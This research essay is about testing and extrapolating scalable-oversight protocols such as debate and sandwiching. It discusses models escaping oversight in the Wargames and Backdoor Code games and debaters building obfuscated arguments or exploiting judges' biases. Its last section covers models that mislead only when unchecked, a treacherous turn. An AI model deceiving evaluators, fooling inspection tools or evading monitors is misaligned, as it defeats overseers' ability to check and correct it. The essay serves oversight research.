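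Formalization would be an imperfect reference. If an AI system fails to formalize a paper, its argument may be wrong or the system may not be good enough. If the system succeeds, the theorem is true, but the system may have repaired a gap that a careful reviewer was right to criticize. Researchers would therefore have to score verdicts on the theorem separately from verdicts on the argument.

In this experiment, the model would be better at the task than any human expert, which is the situation sandwiching is supposed to imitate. But the experiment would work only on questions that a computer can settle. By Cotra's argument about Go, developers need human judgment least for those tasks.

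## From the gaps we can test to larger ones

Nobody can directly measure how well people would oversee a system far more capable than any expert, because nobody could score their verdicts. But researchers can measure how much a protocol helps at several smaller skill gaps, predict how much it will help at a larger one, and then test that prediction. Each successful prediction makes the next one more credible, as long as the next gap is only slightly larger and doesn't introduce a new kind of failure.

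### A design with several domains, evaluators and models

Suppose researchers choose 16 domains. In each one, laypeople, undergraduates, graduate students and specialists judge answers from four models of increasing strength. They judge half the questions with the help of a debate and half without. People and models take the same pretest, which puts them on one Rasch scale. The table shows what the skill gaps might look like in one domain, with abilities in parentheses.

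| Evaluators | Model A (1) | Model B (2) | Model C (3) | Model D (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (−1) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Undergraduates (0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Graduate students (1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Specialists (2) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each kind of evaluator has one pairing with a gap of 2, so the researchers can test the central assumption of sandwiching, that laypeople can stand in for specialists. That assumption is reasonable if debate helps laypeople with model A about as much as it helps specialists with model D. If debate helps only the laypeople, the researchers would learn little about specialists by testing laypeople with even stronger models.

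The researchers save the largest gap, laypeople with model D, for last. They fit a curve to the other results, publish a prediction with a margin of error, and only then run the remaining sessions. Publishing first prevents them from choosing whichever curve happens to fit the final results. Doing the same for specialists with model D would be worthwhile, since the people overseeing a superhuman system will presumably be experts.

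The gaps must also all come from the same source. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output may overwhelm overseers long before experts become unable to understand it. A curve based on hard physics questions wouldn't describe that problem. Since model D may know more than the specialists, the reference answers must come from something other than their judgment, such as machine-checked proofs or later outcomes.

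The experiment is expensive but possible. It needs 10,240 judgments, 20 for each combination of domain, evaluator, model and condition. At 11 minutes each, they would take about 1,900 hours, slightly more than the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment spent on research. Specialists would work about 470 of those hours, or 29 hours in each field.

Carro and colleagues checked on a much smaller scale whether a benefit extends beyond what they had tested. After a debate about one aspect of a technology, they asked some judges about a different aspect. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and they concluded that the benefit transfers. But the p-value was 1.0, so the data don't support that conclusion.

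### Patterns that support or forbid extrapolation

The table shows invented results. The numbers are the percentage points that debate adds to evaluators' accuracy, and the predictions come from a straight line through the results for the first four gaps.

| Pattern | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 | Predicted at gap 5 | Measured at gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
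| Threshold | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Law | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Physics | 16 | 10 | 4 | −2 | −8 | −8 |
| Average of law and physics | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

A steady decline gives the best support for predicting results at a slightly larger gap. The predicted results may still be poor, since this line reaches zero at a gap of about 6.

When there is a threshold, results at smaller gaps don't show that the protocol will fail at larger ones. The final measurement reveals the problem here because the threshold lies between gaps 4 and 5. If it were at gap 7, the prediction for gap 5 would succeed and wrongly reassure the researchers. Irving and Askell suspected that debate has a threshold of this kind, so researchers should be especially cautious when a protocol works equally well at every gap they have tried.

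The average of law and physics looks exactly like a steady decline, and the prediction is correct for that average but wrong for both subjects. Researchers therefore need a separate prediction for each domain. They should also leave out a few domains and try to predict their curves from the others. If they can't, they have no basis for a prediction about a new domain, even one with a small gap.

A prediction also becomes less precise the further it goes beyond the data. Suppose the average benefit at each of the first four gaps has an independent standard error of 4 points. Even if the true relationship is a straight line, the prediction has a standard error of about 5 points at gap 5 and about 14 at gap 10.

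### Why many domains matter more than many participants

If the benefit of a protocol varies between domains, the domains in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. The standard error of the average benefit is then

SE = √(τ² / D + σ² / N)

where D is the number of domains, τ is the standard deviation of the true benefit between domains, N is the total number of judgments, and σ measures the noise in individual judgments. More participants reduce only the second term. If τ is 8 points, four domains leave a standard error of at least 8 / √4 = 4 points, however many people take part. Sixteen domains leave at least 8 / √16 = 2.

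The table adds the noise from individual judgments, assuming that evaluators are right about 70% of the time, that half of the judgments are made with the protocol, and that each judgment comes from a different person. Under these assumptions, σ is about 92 points.

| Domains | 400 judgments | 1,600 judgments | 6,400 judgments | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
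| 16 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Sixteen domains with only 700 judgments in total are as informative as four domains with unlimited judgments. The advantage of sixteen domains is larger in practice, because researchers also have to estimate τ from the same domains. With unlimited judgments and the usual correction for estimating τ, a 95% confidence interval would be about ±13 points for four domains and ±4 for sixteen.

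A spread of 8 points is plausible. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate changed the judges' F1 scores by 14.0, 14.0, 15.7, 1.4 and −0.2 points for the five pairs of models, a standard deviation of about 7.7. This is only a rough guide, because some of that spread is noise and the study compared five model pairs on two kinds of task rather than five domains.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973. Researchers who wanted to know whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs, for example, would test a few dozen words. They treated the participants as a sample of all people, but analyzed the words as if they were the whole language, so a significant result might depend on the particular words they chose. Tal Yarkoni argued in 2022 that the same mistake is common throughout psychology and also affects tasks, images and research sites. One of his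 examples was a replication in which many laboratories tested eyewitness memory with the same video. The laboratories could measure the effect for that video very precisely and still learn little about eyewitness memory in general.

Current research on debate has the same weakness. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, such as by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). But the study used only four stories, and its statistical model had no term for differences between them. If the true effect varied between stories with a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval for stories in general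 would run from about −1 to 18.

The formula assumes that researchers pick domains at random from those they care about. In practice, they would pick domains with reliable reference answers, so even a very precise average might not apply to domains that lack them. Researchers would also learn much less from similar domains, such as mechanics, optics and electromagnetism, than from varied ones, such as mechanics, contract law and medicine.

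### Scaling laws from games between models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play games against each other to measure how oversight changes with the models' ability. The "Guard" model tries to oversee the "Houdini" model, which tries to escape oversight. Each model gets two Elo ratings per game, one for each role, because a model that is good at catching deception may not be equally good at deceiving.

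They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability. For this they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected a relationship with three parts:

- Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't really play the game, so its rating is flat.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating rises in a straight line. The slope α is the number of points it gains in the game for each point of general ability.
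- Above g₂, the rating is flat again because the model already plays as well as possible.

The full three-part curve appeared in a simple counting game. Players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Models below a certain level play badly, and those that discover the winning strategy can't improve further. For the four oversight games, Engels and colleagues used simpler versions of the curve where the data didn't show all three parts.

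| Game | Guard's task | Guard's rating as ability rises | Houdini's rating as ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
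| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The percentages are calculated from the fitted lines, not measured in actual games. They assume "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each would both succeed 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that would work best, assuming that the lines never level off. The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by flipping a coin.

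The slopes vary so much between games that nobody could have predicted one game's results from another's. They also vary within debate, where judges' ratings rose with general ability on three sets of questions but were mostly flat on a fourth. This variation is the third pattern above, different curves for different domains, and the main reason not to apply these success rates to oversight in general.

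A slope can also measure something other than what researchers care about. Stronger models did better at planting backdoors, but only because more of their modified programs worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect. Someone extrapolating from the ratings would mistake this for growing skill at deception. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. It introduced the same fictional scientist in 12% of the games, so the results may partly reflect the narrator's tendencies.

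The games are even weaker evidence about people, because every player was a model. People don't have Chatbot Arena ratings, so it isn't clear where a layperson or a physicist would fall on these curves. People's abilities also vary more across tasks than a single rating suggests. And the models were told to deceive, whereas a system that learned to deceive during training might do it better.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that general ability may be the wrong quantity to use even for models. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, judges became tens of percentage points less likely to check the answer themselves once they had a critic's opinion. Researchers who run the crossed experiment should therefore record how often evaluators check claims as well as how often they judge correctly. A sudden change in checking may explain a threshold or give early warning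 of one.

### What Yudkowsky and Hubinger said about sandwiching

Cotra circulated a draft of the sandwiching proposal in early 2021, and two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, commented on it. Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected, but he and Hubinger both had serious reservations.

Yudkowsky's main concern was that nobody knows what a model is thinking. He preferred that researchers study where GPT-3 keeps its medical knowledge and how to make it use that knowledge, rather than look for better ways to apply pressure from outside. Choosing better domains or evaluators can't address this objection, because sandwiching experiments measure a model by its output.

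Yudkowsky also thought researchers would be tempted to extrapolate carelessly. A method might work in an experiment only because the model couldn't yet predict human psychology in detail, because researchers had optimized it only slightly, or because the test conditions resembled the training conditions. He wanted researchers to list such conditions explicitly, though he didn't think the experiments were useless.

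Researchers can use the crossed design to measure some of these conditions. They can train debaters for different lengths of time against each group of evaluators and see whether the protocol gets worse with more training. They can also test it in domains left out of training, but they can't test how it would work with a model that understands people far better than any current model.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that people who are hard to fool can check a method designed for people who are easy to fool, but only if researchers don't try too many times. If they test 20 useless protocols at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect one to look successful. Similarly, once researchers have seen the result for the largest gap and changed the protocol in response, that gap is no longer a fair test of their predictions, and they need a new one.

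Hubinger worried that most of the effort would go into engineering for particular tasks, such as getting a model to give good medical advice. He suggested working directly on getting models to answer honestly. Cotra replied that this might lead researchers to correct errors that people can already notice, when the interesting problem is getting a model to add to what people know. Hubinger found this persuasive, though he still expected some wasted engineering. Testing in many domains helps with this problem, because a method that researchers have to rebuild for every subject will do badly in an experiment with 16 subjects.

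Cotra also suggested a test for models that are better than every expert. Researchers would give experts and ordinary people the same kinds of help and have each group train a model. If the help works well enough, the evaluators' own knowledge shouldn't matter much, so the two models should behave similarly. In the crossed experiment, the verdicts of laypeople and specialists would likewise become more alike with the protocol. The test is useful because it doesn't need reference answers, but both groups might agree because the model has misled them in the same way.

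### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a problem in debates between people about physics questions. Their judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were careful thinkers who didn't know physics well. Even so, a dishonest debater could often construct what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither debater could locate.

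Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. An honest debater can prove with a standard test that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X apart from itself. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors.

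The dishonest debater can again replace the false claim with two new ones, only one of which is false. If the true claims are also split in two each round, ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding it. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge would have trouble telling the two situations apart.

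In the RSA example, the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, which gives the judge a reason to be suspicious. Barnes and Christiano found no such reason for suspicion in their physics debates. More skilled evaluators wouldn't necessarily help, since the honest debaters knew physics and couldn't find the flaw either.

Choosing the right domain can at least reveal the problem. In debates about a hidden story, one quotation is often enough to refute a false claim, so a protocol could do very well on QuALITY and still fail on obfuscated arguments. Researchers need subjects with long chains of reasoning, such as physics, mathematics and programming. Debaters must also be free to build arguments whose flaws they can't locate themselves. Planted errors aren't enough, because whoever planted an error knows where it is.

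In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol meant to solve the problem. One debater, the prover, splits an argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the RSA example, the estimator could give both claims a probability of 50%. A dishonest prover who doesn't know which claim is false can't reliably say which probability is wrong, so it gains nothing on average, and the estimator no longer has to find the flaw.

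Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can stop a dishonest prover from winning, and that it doesn't need much more computing power than the prover to do so. An honest prover can also win, but only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

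A long proof shows why stability matters. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and errors in the steps are independent. If each step is 99.99% likely to be right, the whole proof is about 90% likely to be right, but if each is 99.9% likely, the proof is only about 37% likely to be right. An estimator that slightly underestimates the probability of every step could therefore give a correct proof a low probability. By contrast, when a program has many independent tests, doubts about a few of them barely change the overall conclusion.

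The protocol rejects a true answer if the only argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, since false arguments still lose. That is reasonable, but a protocol that rejects most true answers would be of little use to a developer. Barnes considered the proof impressive but didn't think it solved the original physics examples, where the difficulty was accepting honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones. The theory also relies on humans judging the smallest claims correctly. If people share a misconception about one of those claims, the prover can exploit it.

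It is unknown how often real questions have stable arguments. AISI notes in its research agenda that nobody had tested the protocol empirically, and asks for trials with people. It also asks for experiments that make small changes to an oversight protocol's inputs and measure how much the verdict changes. Domains with several independent sources of evidence, such as medical diagnosis, would probably suit the protocol better than long proofs. Comparing the two would test the theory directly.

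Barnes has since argued for experiments with well-trained judges who study each case closely, and for asking whether a protocol is very reliable instead of whether it is significantly better than a baseline. Detecting small improvements takes many judgments, which encourages researchers to use quick, easy questions. This is a fair criticism of the crossed experiment, which allows only 11 minutes per judgment. Researchers could add a few long debates in each domain and look specifically for obfuscated arguments.

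### Models that mislead only when it works

Every result in the crossed experiment comes from a question with a reference answer. A model that could recognize such questions might answer them honestly and mislead people only when nobody could check. The protocol's benefit would then look steady at every gap researchers could test, and disappear once they relied on the protocol. Researchers call this sudden change a treacherous turn.

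Cotra acknowledged that sandwiching isn't designed to prevent this, but she argued that few other kinds of research had a practical way to tackle the problem directly. She also argued that a large part of the risk comes from more ordinary failures, which sandwiching does address. And she thought small-scale treachery would probably appear before the dangerous kind, so researchers could look for domains where it is most likely and study it there.

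There is already some evidence that misleading the judge can help a debater win. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, rewritten arguments moved verdicts toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one model judge's verdict, so an average debater would probably have less influence. But training would select for persuasive arguments in much the same way. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

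The choice of evaluators can help detect this behavior. Researchers could tell the same model that it is arguing before laypeople in some sessions and before specialists in others, and have independent experts count its misleading claims. If it misleads the laypeople more often, it is adapting to what each audience can catch. Domains where false claims are easy to make and slow to check, such as evidence law, would suit this test. But a model that suspects experts will read the transcripts later might be honest with everyone, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

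The remaining proposals depend on seeing how a model reaches its answers. In the discussion of Cotra's draft, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that evaluators who could see a model's reasoning could reward it for being right for the right reasons. Cotra worried that this would train models to look good to whatever tools people used to inspect them. Hubinger thought the risk was manageable if the only pressure on the tools came from training, but not if the model itself was trying to deceive them. He wrote that "we've already lost" by the time a model is actively trying to trick the tools, so he wanted to use them early to keep a model from becoming deceptive.
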